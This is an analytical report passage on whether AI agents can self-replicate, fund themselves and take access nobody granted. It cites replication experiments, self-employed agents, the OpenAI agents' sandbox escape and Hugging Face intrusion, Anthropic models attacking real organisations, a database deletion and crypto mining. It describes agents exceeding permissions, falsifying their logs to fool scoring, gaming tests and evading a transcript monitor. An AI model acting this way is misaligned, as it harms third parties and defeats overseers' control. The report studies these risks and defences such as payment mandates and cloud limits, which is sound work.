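| Qwen3.5-122B | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 27% |

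Refusals cut GPT-5.4's success rate by more than half, so propensity mattered. Refusals are a weaker protection in open-weight models like Qwen because, as AISI notes, anyone with the weights can cheaply train them away.

In another test, a person gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a machine in Canada. The model copied itself to the United States, that copy spread to Finland, and the Finnish copy spread to India. The chain took 2 hours 41 minutes, and the last copy was ready to continue when the researchers stopped it.

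These results show that models can carry out the technical steps, but in easy conditions. Each target had one simple weakness and no other defences. The researchers also supplied every machine, with the expensive chips needed to run a model. An escaped agent would have to find such machines or pay for them.

An agent that could pay for a computer would not need to break into one, but it would still have to copy itself there, which was often the harder part. Qwen3.5-122B took full control of the target in 64% of the runs in which it did not refuse, but produced a working copy in only 19%. Air and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which an older Qwen model succeeded 70% of the time when researchers gave it direct access to the second computer. The two experiments are too different to compare precisely, but direct access very likely helps.

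Anthropic researchers have tried much cheaper hardware. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes a paper in which they linked 15 television boxes, at about $55 each, and ran a model with 26 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers, or weights) across them. The model produced 0.39 tokens a second. In a separate test on eight simulated devices, the model GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials. The researchers had left an unprotected way into each device, so they treated the result as an upper bound. They wrote that they "don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

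Smaller models run faster on cheap machines, but they are less capable. Saxton ran a one-billion-parameter model on the small computer that controls the lights in his house and gave it a list of three devices. The model tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist.

A test that ends when a copy answers its first request also doesn't show whether the copy can keep running. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) adds a scenario in which an automated process keeps shutting down parts of the agent's service to free up resources. This is closer to what an escaped agent would face, though people looking for it would presumably be harder to evade than a timed process.

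The October 2026 review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* calls the evidence on replication speculative and conflicting. It considers two 2025 studies, one that mildly supports the idea that agents can replicate and another, RepliBench, that mildly counts against it. It finds that neither showed an agent replicating for long through a realistic series of obstacles. The Palisade experiment supplies some of the missing evidence on copying, but none on earning money or evading pursuit. Sourbut, who co-wrote RepliBench and so has no obvious reason to play down the danger, still described full escape as hypothetical, though perhaps near, in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026).

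### Agents that copy only their scaffold

An agent can also copy just its scaffold and buy model access for the new copy. RepliBench included this possibility under the label "API only", and the essay *Personality self-replicators* examines it at length.

The essay's example is OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. The files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another come to about 50 kilobytes of text, and the rest of the software is free to download. The weights of a model with 500 billion parameters take up about a terabyte, or 20 million times as much. Over a slow home connection of 10 megabits per second, the text files would upload in a fraction of a second, while the weights would take more than nine days.

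In the essay's example, Alice tells her agent to put a copy of itself on a rented server. The agent does this through her cloud account while she sleeps, so there are then two agents with the same instructions and personality. This is harmless as long as Alice knows about both and can switch them off.

An agent that copies only its scaffold has small files to move, but it depends on an outside company for the model. That company can disable every copy that uses its model by cutting off access, wherever the servers are. An agent that runs its own copy of the model's weights avoids this dependence, but it needs far more expensive hardware, which is harder to pay for and probably easier to notice.

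According to the essay, a scaffold can switch to another model, but for now only the most advanced models work well in agents that run for long periods, so there are few companies to switch between. As freely available models improve, the agent will have more choice, and any one company will have less power to cut it off. People could also shut down the server, block the agent's money or exploit flaws in its software, but they would have to notice the agent first. From outside, it would look like any other small program that sends requests to a language model.

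*Personality self-replicators* compares the likely harm to that of computer viruses, which waste money and time but do not threaten civilisation. Such an agent could be very persistent while doing little damage, a combination that Apollo's three degrees do not cover. The essay also predicts natural selection among the copies. If their files change a little with each copying, the versions that spread best will become more common, even if nobody designed them to spread.

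### The break-even sum

Suppose an agent earns *e* dollars a day and its computers and model access cost *c*. It can continue indefinitely if *e* is at least *c*. If it earns less and starts with savings *S*, it lasts

*S* / (*c* − *e*) days.

For an agent that runs on its own copy of its weights, the main cost is hardware. If it rents *n* chips at *h* dollars an hour each, its daily cost is *c* = 24*nh*. In the Palisade experiment, Qwen3.6-27B ran on one data-centre chip and Qwen3.5-122B on two. Rents vary, but the table assumes $2 an hour for each chip.

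For an agent that copies only its scaffold, the main costs are usually a small server and model access. *79 days 2370 spent 50 earned*, by samiopenlife, presents an AI agent's own accounts, which show spending of $30 a day. In Manifund's *Can an AI agent pay for itself*, a developer seeking funding to continue a similar experiment budgets $3,000 for six months of servers and model calls.

| Agent | Basis of the cost | Daily income needed |
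|---|---|---|
| Own weights, one rented chip | Assumed rent of $2 an hour | $48 |
| Own weights, two rented chips | Same rent for each | $96 |
| Own weights, 15 television boxes | $825 spread over a year, without electricity | $2.26 |
| Scaffold only, samiopenlife | $2,370 over 79 days | $30 |
| Scaffold only, Manifund budget | $3,000 over six months | $16 |

At 0.39 tokens a second, the television boxes produce only about 34,000 tokens a day, at a cost of $67 per million tokens. The guide to Codex's costs implies a lowest rate of about $5 per million for a far more capable model, so an agent trying to pay for itself would do better to buy model access than to run a model on such boxes.

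None of these sums is large, and in most rich countries a person who earned $48 a day from a business would not call it a success. But the agent behind samiopenlife earned only $50 in 79 days, or about 63 cents a day. To break even, it would have to earn 47 times as much, or its costs would have to halve nearly six times while its income stayed the same.

To copy itself, an agent must also earn more than it spends. If each copy needs $600 to get started and an agent earns $10 a day after costs, it can pay for a new copy every 60 days. If every copy did as well as the first, one agent would become about 64 in a year. Such growth is unlikely if the copies all look for the same customers.

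### Agents that had to earn a living

Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* reports that a Japanese research project gave six agents $600 each and no further instructions. Five ran out of money, but the sixth, called Sami, was still running after five months. Sami appears to be the agent that writes as samiopenlife. At that agent's reported rates of spending and earning, $600 would have lasted about 20 days. If both the article and these figures are right, somebody else paid at least $1,720 of the agent's costs in the first 79 days, so "self-employed" overstates its independence.

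The agent spent much of its time writing. It published 45 articles on one site and built another where AI agents could comment on each other's work. This used tokens but, by the agent's own account, earned no money directly. The agent found few things to do that anyone would pay for.

Other agents failed in more ordinary ways. *The Graveyard*, a page by build or die, lists 66 agents that have stopped, many because their deposit ran out and some because users switched them off. Each has a short farewell. One wrote that it regretted having only just added a form for collecting email subscribers. Another spent its last days looking for some emails in the wrong folder. The page covers only agents that stopped, so it doesn't show how many survived. The Manifund applicant also reports a negative result, and his budget includes $2,500 for his own time, which an agent working alone would not have.

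AI models have also done badly at running shops. *Import AI 427* (Clark, 2025) describes vending machines that Andon Labs put under the control of AI models. One model charged $1 for $50 of future credit. Another invented a board of directors, which then elected a real customer as chief executive. A third insisted that it had a tool for filling online shopping carts, although no such tool existed.

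These experiments are small and mostly informal, and the vending machine ones date from 2025. Models have since become much better at long tasks, so the losses are weak evidence of what the best current model could earn if a competent team set it up. The experiments do suggest that agents are worse at choosing what is worth doing than at doing it. METR found the same weakness when it asked models to design new tests.

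### Automaton

In February 2026 the entrepreneur Sigil Wen released Automaton, an agent whose stated purpose was to support itself. His definition of it includes the sentence "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* quotes his claim that it was the first AI that "earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human".

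Each Automaton gets a cryptocurrency wallet. Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* explains that the agent wakes at intervals and checks its balance and its tasks. It spends less when money runs low and stops running when the balance reaches zero. It buys servers and model access from Conway Cloud, a marketplace linked to the project, which takes payment through the x402 method and requires no account or proof of identity. According to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, an agent that is profitable enough can create "sub-agents" with their own wallets and starting funds, and these also stop if they earn nothing.

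The evidence that Automatons support themselves is poor. MEXC reports more than 18,000 registered agents within days, but registering an agent doesn't mean that it earned anything. A speculative token named after the project briefly reached a market value above $11 million, but that reflected what people paid for the token, not for agents' work. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) summarises an interview in which Wen said that thousands of agents were running and using up $1,000 of server credit within minutes as they competed for revenue, which is evidence of spending but not of earnings. Bankless wrote that nobody had yet verified whether Conway Cloud worked at any meaningful scale.

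The project also depends on people more than its slogans suggest. Wen reported that he bought more servers for Conway Cloud himself. An agent that gets both its server and its model from one marketplace stops running if that marketplace closes. The models' makers could also refuse to supply them.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answered Wen with "Bro, this is wrong." Bankless reports that he objected to agents that lengthen "the feedback loop between humans and AI" and wanted Ethereum to provide guardrails for AI. Wu Shuo Blockchain's *Web4 Outlook* (2026) dates the dispute to 20 February. Wen argued that it was safer to build autonomous AI in the open than in private, and the developer Nader Dabit defended the project as the kind of strange experiment that has often benefited crypto.

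Buterin has the stronger argument, because his objection doesn't depend on whether the agents make a profit. An agent that loses money can still act without supervision until its money runs out, and its owner can add more. Openness lets outsiders study the design, but it also lets anyone remove the rule that stops the agent when its balance reaches zero.

Researchers worry that training might give a model a wish to survive. In Automaton, a person wrote survival into the agent's purpose, so a well-behaved model could pursue it just by following instructions. Developers can train their models to refuse such instructions, but this doesn't help when people use other models.

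### Policing and competition

In 2024, METR analyzed the whole route as a single threat, which it called "rogue replication". In its scenario, AI systems outside anyone's control obtain money, buy computing power, run many copies and keep them out of reach of the authorities. Air and colleagues describe METR's analysis as being about agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. METR found no decisive barrier, meaning that no single obstacle looked certain to stop such agents, but several surmountable obstacles together can still make success unlikely.

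One objection is that people could easily police the computers that agents run on, because an agent operating at scale would be conspicuous. Ten thousand copies, each on its own rented chip, would cost $480,000 a day at the rent assumed above, or about $175 million a year. A supplier of that many chips would want to know who the customer was, and investigators could follow the payments.

The objection is much weaker for small numbers of copies. Twenty copies would cost under $1,000 a day, and many lawful customers spend that much. If the copies used different suppliers and did not depend on each other, finding one would not reveal the rest. Authorities could probably keep such a population small without being sure of removing it entirely. Whether a small population matters depends on how capable each copy is.

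The other objection is economic. *Personality self-replicators* predicts that agents will be competitive because they can work for much less than a person, but their rivals will increasingly be other agents. Suppose a runaway agent spends $30 a day and can earn $40 by writing product descriptions, while a lawful company can do the same work with a similar model for $16 a day. If competition pushes the income from the work down to $20 a day, the company still makes a profit, but the runaway agent loses $10 a day. The agent also has to hide and to replace any server that a supplier closes. Cheaper models would not help it much, because the company could use them too.

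This seems to be the stronger objection, but it applies only to income that lawful companies compete for. It doesn't apply to fraud, where a runaway agent would compete with criminals, or to donations. A few devoted supporters could pay an agent's costs, as somebody appears to have paid Sami's.

METR gave the replication threshold lower priority despite finding no decisive barrier, and AI companies have also given replication less priority. Air and colleagues recount that Anthropic's safety policy once made autonomous replication a trigger for stricter safeguards. Anthropic reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and removed it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up a model's release.

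There is a reasonable case for the lower ranking. A competent engineer can rent servers and keep them running, while most routes to catastrophe require rarer abilities, such as expert hacking or improving AI systems. A developer learns more about the danger by testing for those abilities directly. But runaway copies would make other problems harder to fix. If governments agreed to pause AI development, they could send the staff of AI companies home, but an agent outside anyone's control would have no reason to comply. Anthropic's timing is also awkward, because it dropped the threshold in the same year that one of its models completed Palisade's test in 81% of the runs it did not refuse, up from 6% for a model released nine months earlier.

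The break-even calculation applies only to agents that have to pay for their own computing. Matthew Gray, a researcher at MIRI whom Сизов quotes, thinks unauthorised copying may be more plausible inside AI companies, where the computers are already running and someone else pays for them. An agent there would not need customers, but it would need access to machines that nobody had meant it to use.

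## Whether models take access that nobody gave them

In several incidents in 2025 and 2026, AI agents used credentials, networks and computers that nobody had meant them to use. These incidents are the best evidence so far on whether limits on granted access fail against capable systems. The simplest involved one coding agent and a stray key, while the largest involved about 700 agents that took part in breaking into another company.

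### A key in an unrelated file

A coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, in an accident that the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page dates to 24 April 2026. The agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test copy of the company's system when it came across a mismatched credential. The AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) reports that the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It found a token in a file unrelated to its task and, with a single call, deleted the database and the backups stored alongside it.

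The disruption lasted 30 hours. PocketOS used a three-month-old backup until Railway, its cloud host, restored the lost data, according to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*. *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* (2026) reports that the company had not realised the token allowed deletions, and cautions that some of the details come from the agent's own account.

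This took initiative but hardly any skill. A narrower token would have prevented the deletion, and a confirmation step might have. The case is therefore a poor test of which safeguards capable systems can get past. It does show that an agent's real access includes every credential it can find, even one its owner has forgotten.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI used ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to attack a program through one particular flaw. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they found ways to get online through a shared internal service that let them install software.

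METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. The problems had started weeks earlier, in training and in other tests.

| Date in 2026 | What agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a message for other agents on the shared service | |
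| 26 May | Reached the internet through the service | Around this time, an OpenAI team saw forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of the service | A security tool raised an alert, but staff let the test continue |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI replaced it and withdrew the agents' credentials |
| 7–8 July | Got online again by another route | OpenAI had resumed its hacking tests on 7 July |
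| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access on 13 July |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
| 19 July | Took control of parts of OpenAI's own systems | An alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion, told Hugging Face and then the public |

Agents therefore had forbidden internet access, on and off, for almost eight weeks. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The staff who investigated the June alert already knew that agents were using the service to exchange messages, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not learn how significant this was.

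The agents entered Hugging Face with credentials that its users had left exposed online, and then exploited flaws in its systems. They ran commands on 41 of the workers that process its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one worker to having administrator-level access in several parts of the company's infrastructure. The Decoder reports that they took roughly 17,600 actions in total over two and a half days. The agents also used accounts at other companies. Forlini (2026) counts four accounts on four services in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

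Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to monitoring software that uses AI to pick out real threats from routine alerts. The company could tell that agents were behind the attack, but not whose agents they were. It found no sign that they had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site, and it reported the intrusion to the police.

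OpenAI discovered its own part while investigating the 19 July alert, which concerned activity inside OpenAI. Agents running on a different unreleased model had found keys left over from the earlier break-ins. Staff then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials.

### Why the agents joined in

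OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to cheat by finding the answers to the test. METR investigated for six days with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and reached a slightly different conclusion. Among 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, it found that about 60% were mainly trying to learn how the test would be scored, while about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or records of other attempts.

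Many of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Within hours of starting to exchange messages, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they thought the scoring system would check how they had obtained the answer, so they looked for ways to deceive it. Hundreds of agents broke into a company to get past this check, but OpenAI had not set one up.

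About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. With so many agents trying, at least one is likely to find a way out, even if each has only a small chance. One success was enough here because the agent that found a route could tell the others.

The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data because it considered this manipulative. METR found that at most six agents considered alerting a person, and none alerted anyone.

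These findings are less certain than the dates. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. This was one of the two models under investigation. METR did not notice it lying, but could not rule this out.

OpenAI concluded that training was partly to blame. Its models had sometimes earned rewards for completing tasks in unintended ways, and in one training run they probed their surroundings more and more often. The research model was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol but had extra training in persistence and teamwork. Its 95% share isn't enough to conclude that this training made the difference without knowing how many agents of each kind OpenAI had started.

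A later OpenAI test gives better evidence. In preliminary experiments, models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI gave them the scaffold and instructions that its customers' agents receive. Much of the behaviour therefore depended on how OpenAI had set the models up, not on capability alone.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. In August the company found a fourth case, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

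In each test, a model had to retrieve secret information from a target machine. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a real connection open. The runs took about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
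- **An internal research model** broke into outside accounts and stopped when it realised that they were real. Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points, and the model usually continued, so stopping may have been luck.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems after it had tried and failed to abandon its task.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

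The Mythos 5 case is also a small test of financial limits. The model needed an email address to publish anything, and it tried to buy a phone number to get one. It looked for payment credentials and cryptocurrency but could not make the purchase. It then found a free email service. Lack of money kept the model from buying a phone number but not from finding a free alternative, which counts somewhat against Denton's claim that AI systems cannot act at a meaningful scale without financial access.

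In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures than to misalignment, largely because the models had kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September, it had changed its view. It reran the Mythos 5 episode with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but attacked anyway, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the preceding work, were much more likely to judge that the systems were real.

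Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and that it had been reckless. This seems right, because an employee who finds a new reason to ignore every warning sign is reckless, not just misinformed. But Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the exercise.

The company believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. Agents whose work requires the internet cannot be isolated in this way. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

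Monitoring has gaps too. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. Those that can block an action as it happens caught them reliably, but one kind that reviews transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case. The model's written reasoning led this monitor to classify everything as simulated.

### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

The agents in these cases all seem to have been trying to complete a task. ROME, a coding agent trained on Alibaba's cloud, may be an exception. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduces ROME, reports that a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The team first suspected an outside attacker or a configuration error, but the alerts continued, and their timing matched times when the agent was running code.

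The agent had diverted some of the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency. In another instance, it had opened a connection to an outside computer that could have weakened the team's control. The agent's instructions did not include either action, and its tasks did not require them. In this report's terms, the hardware was already one of the agent's affordances, but the agent had no permission to use it this way.

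Mining turns computing power into money, so this is what people who worry about self-funding agents would look for. The team's account leaves out how long the mining lasted, how much it earned and what the agent meant to do with the money. The paper calls such behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of training. The mining could equally have been aimless, since an agent in training tries many actions and its training data probably included a lot about mining. The agent's reasoning at the time would be the best evidence for which explanation is right, but the account does not quote it.

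### Weak limits or capable agents

Limits on access did not hold in any of these cases. People had also left something open in each one.

| Case | What people had left open | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | A powerful token in a file the agent could read | The company, after losing its data |
| OpenAI's agents | A shared service with a way online, and credentials exposed on the internet | Hugging Face first, then OpenAI about a week later |
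| Anthropic's four incidents | An internet connection | Anthropic, in later searches of its records |
| ROME | Outgoing connections from the training servers | The cloud provider's firewall |

That explains nearly all of what happened in the PocketOS and Anthropic cases. Using a working token or an open connection took little skill, although the models showed considerable skill in what they did next. These cases are evidence that people set limits badly, but only weak evidence that well-set limits would fail.

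The Hugging Face incident is different because the agents also exploited flaws that nobody had known about. An administrator who had reviewed every permission would still have missed them. After OpenAI closed the first route and resumed its tests, the agents were online again within about a day. The incident is the strongest evidence so far that capable systems can get access that nobody gave them.

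However, it comes from an extreme setting. OpenAI had told a large number of agents to hack, removed safeguards and given them a long time to work on tasks that many of them could not solve. Most companies' agents do not face that combination. OpenAI concluded that least privilege and isolation are still vital but that no single control is fully robust, so it now wants several independent ones. A credential shared by many agents, as on OpenAI's service, undermines that independence.

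METR's evidence suggests that the agents' motives are more reassuring than their abilities. Several agents volunteered to end their own runs to gather information for the others, which an agent trying to preserve itself would be unlikely to do. One coordinator told an agent to go ahead with an experiment only if it would "accept permadeath". Forlini quotes a Hugging Face employee who noticed that the agents made every destructive request to the company's cloud as a trial run, which makes no actual changes.

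An agent that is only working on a task can still do much of what an escape would require. The agents created administrator accounts for later use, and some handed their work to successors before their time ran out. They also developed ways to falsify the record of their own actions. METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small tests, and the agents were usually trying to fool the scoring system. A system that was actually trying to escape could use the same methods against people.

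By the definition used here, the Hugging Face incident was a very serious deviation, but people could still stop the agents once they knew about them. OpenAI began stopping the tests within six hours of the 19 July alert, and it reported by 23 July that it had shut down the research model and related models, apart from one version that it found later.

### Newer models in simulated tests

Anthropic has since built tests that recreate parts of its own and other companies' incidents. One task had no solution within its permitted scope, and others required probing or breaking out of the sandbox. Of the models tested, Mythos 5 was the most willing to leave its sandbox or act against outsiders. In a simulation of its own incident, it was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The rate was about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

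The drop suggests that developers can make a new model less likely than its predecessor to take access it wasn't given, which supports the case for working on motives. It also counts against any simple rule that each new model will take more access than the last. Anthropic found that extra alignment training made a model less likely to interpret evidence in whatever way suited its task, and thinks this may explain some of the improvement.

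A rate of about 30% is still far too high to go without limits. Anthropic also designed these tests after the incidents. Its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious, and it expects that other gaps remain.

Models' awareness of being tested makes the results harder to interpret. The drop would mean less if the newer models sometimes behaved well only because they suspected a test. But suspecting a test could also make models behave worse, because those two models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. On a real network they might have stopped, or they might have convinced themselves that it was simulated too, as Mythos 5 did.

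## Whether payment, identity and cloud controls can stop an agent

If an agent ignores warning signs, as Mythos 5 did, someone else has to stop it. Banks, cryptocurrency companies, cloud providers and sellers of AI models each control something most agents need. How much this helps depends on how fast they can act and whether they can tell which customer is the agent.

### Card payments with a mandate

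When a bank approves a card payment, it checks the card but not whether the purchase follows the owner's instructions. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may know how much a shopping agent spent without knowing what its owner agreed to. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a standard led by Google, is meant to close this gap by attaching the owner's instructions to the payment.

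Suppose an office manager wants an agent to restock printer paper while she is on holiday. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase would go roughly as follows.

1. The agent drafts a mandate, a digital record of what it may buy: printer paper from either of two shops, say, for up to $60. The mandate should expire as soon as the task allows.
2. The manager reads the mandate on a screen that no AI model controls, and signs it. The mandate includes the agent's own key, so another agent cannot use it.
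3. The agent chooses paper for $48. The shop signs the order, and the agent signs a second mandate for exactly that order.
4. The shop and the company that supplies the payment details check the order against the manager's limits. They must do this with ordinary code, not an AI model.
5. If the order passes, the payment goes ahead. The shop and its payment processor issue signed receipts, which can serve as evidence in a dispute.

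An order for $600 of paper would fail the check whether the agent had misread the stock level or meant to resell the paper. The check happens before payment, so nobody has to notice the problem in time.

However, the check covers only what the manager thought to write down. In *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, the law firm Goodwin gives the example of an agent booking a connecting flight that satisfies all its instructions but leaves the passenger one hour to clear customs and recheck their bags.

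An agent can also avoid the system by paying without a mandate through a shopping site's normal checkout page, using a card saved there, as Fowler's agent did when it bought the eggs. Banks could refuse payments from agents that have no mandate, but they would first have to recognise that an agent was paying.

### Stablecoin payments through x402

x402, the payment method that Automaton's marketplace uses, works differently. It usually moves stablecoins, which are cryptocurrency tokens that the issuer promises to redeem for a fixed sum, such as one dollar. Coinbase's *How x402 Works* describes the steps.

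1. The agent's software asks a seller's server for something that costs money, such as a page of data.
2. The server replies with the web's standard code 402, "Payment Required", and its payment terms.
3. The agent's wallet, the software that holds its keys, signs a transfer.
4. The agent repeats the request with the signed transfer attached.
5. The seller checks the transfer, submits it to a blockchain (a shared public ledger) and delivers the data.

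An agent paying through x402 needs no account with the seller. Sellers can hire a company called a facilitator to check and submit the transfers. Coinbase runs one that declines payments involving sanctioned or high-risk addresses, but a seller can check and submit transfers itself and skip the screening. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, describes x402 as a negotiation protocol and not a payment system, so no single operator could switch it off for a misbehaving agent.

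The payments are also tiny. According to Coinbase's *CDP Facilitator*, the company's service has handled more than 100 million transactions worth $28 million on two blockchains, averaging about 28 cents each. A rule that flags large payments would miss nearly all of them, so a limit on the daily total would be more useful.

In *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) divide payments into three layers. In the intent layer, an agent works out what to buy. In the authorisation layer, fixed rules determine whether the payment may proceed. In the settlement layer, the money moves, and the transfer may be irreversible. They recommend confining the unpredictable reasoning of AI models to the intent layer.

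AP2 belongs to the authorisation layer. x402 is harder to place, and the IMF note mentions it in connection with all three layers. If an agent holds the key to an unrestricted wallet, it authorises a payment simply by deciding to make it, so there is effectively no separate authorisation layer.

An owner can restore that layer with a wallet that enforces spending limits or a list of approved sellers. Privy's *Sanctions screening for x402 payments* shows developers how to block a payment to a sanctioned address before the wallet signs it, though they have to decide which rules their own app needs. These controls protect owners who set up their agents carefully, but they don't restrict an agent that has created its own wallet with free software.

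### Whether crypto companies can refuse service

Denton answered that crypto still depends on companies that can block transactions. That is true of the largest stablecoins, but recent cases suggest the companies may act too late.

The U.S. *GENIUS Act* (2025) requires American stablecoin issuers to be able to block and freeze illegal transactions and to obey lawful orders. Circle can already block and freeze transactions in its stablecoin, USDC. The Block's *New York judge grants relief to Multichain liquidators* explains that when Circle adds an address to a blacklist in the token's program, the USDC at that address can no longer move.

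An issuer can freeze tokens even when they are in a private wallet. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, describes a case in which a Wisconsin court ordered Circle to freeze about 381,000 stolen USDC in such a wallet, and Circle did so immediately. Circle later said it could not carry out a warrant to cancel the tokens and issue new ones to the sheriff. A freeze would still be enough to stop an agent from spending them.

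Circle waits for an order before freezing USDC. In April 2026, hackers linked to North Korea took $285 million from Drift, a crypto exchange. Kubinec (2026) reports in *Tether extends $127.5 million in funding to crypto platform Drift* that they converted the money into USDC and moved it off the blockchain where Drift operates. Many customers blamed Circle for not freezing it. Circle's chief executive replied that freezing money at the company's own discretion would create a "moral quandary". According to Gizmodo, the blockchain investigator ZachXBT has linked Circle's inaction to several thefts since 2022 with combined losses of more than $420 million.

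Circle has a reasonable case, since few people would want a private company to confiscate money on suspicion. But Circle accepts in *When Open Systems Are Tested* (2026) that the technical tools for faster intervention exist and that the laws to authorise it are still incomplete.

A theft of $285 million did not bring a freeze in time, so a freeze is unlikely to stop an agent that spends $30 a day. An order under the act must also identify the tokens or accounts "with reasonable particularity", so investigators would have to find the agent's wallets first. The issuer must verify its own account holders, but people can pass tokens to each other without becoming its customers. An agent could also hold bitcoin, which has no issuer, although fewer sellers might accept it.

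Denton's claim therefore holds for large sums in known wallets. For a small agent with its own money, the company selling it a server is probably a better place to intervene.

### Limits inside a cloud account

Cloud companies enforce limits on their customers' accounts, but customers have to set most of them. Some limits take effect before an agent spends anything, while others take effect a day later.

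AWS's budget tool reacts slowly because even its automatic responses depend on delayed billing data, InfoQ reports. A three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month was charged $14,000 for a single day after attackers copied long-lived keys from one of its servers and used them to run Claude models through AWS. No agent had misbehaved, but a budget alert would have been just as late for a runaway agent.

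A rule that blocks certain requests works faster. A company can bar an account from starting large servers or using AI models that the job does not require, and AWS then rejects those requests. For anything the rules allow, alerts based on the event log can arrive within minutes.

A limit on server size alone does not cap spending. An agent restricted to $5-a-month servers could still start a thousand of them, at $5,000 a month, if it kept repeating its set-up template as the DN42 agent did. Adding a limit of ten servers would keep server costs to at most $50 a month, even if nobody read the alerts.

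Credentials can have limits too. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, published by the internet company Cloudflare, proposes giving an agent a new credential for each task. The credential expires when the task ends and works only alongside a second key that the scaffold holds, so a copied credential is useless on its own. The PocketOS agent found a token in an unrelated file, and a token of this kind would have been much less useful to it.

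Silverlock also proposes a "Trust Ratchet", which can remove permissions during a task but never restore them. In the earlier example of the slow sales report, when the agent asked for the customer table, the system would withdraw the agent's permission to make folders public before releasing the data. The later request to publish the folder would then fail. Silverlock acknowledges that such broad rules will also block harmless work.

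The design works only if all the agent's traffic passes through the checkpoints. A side route, like the shared service that OpenAI's agents used to get online, would defeat it. Letting a credential expire also does not shut down servers that are already running, so a careful customer would give each server its own shutdown time.

All these limits apply to an account that a careful person controls. If an agent opens an account elsewhere or uses a stranger's account, the settings chosen by the agent's owner do not apply there.

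### Identity checks and agent identifiers

Identity checks could make it harder for an agent to open that second account. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office a year later without finalizing the rule.

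Such a rule might have stopped the models in RepliBench, which all failed identity checks. But it was written to address foreign hackers, and an agent could use an account whose owner had already passed the check. It could also pay someone to open an account, or rent from a company in a country with no such rule. The check would still raise the agent's costs and give investigators a name to start from, which is useful even if it is the name of someone the agent hired.

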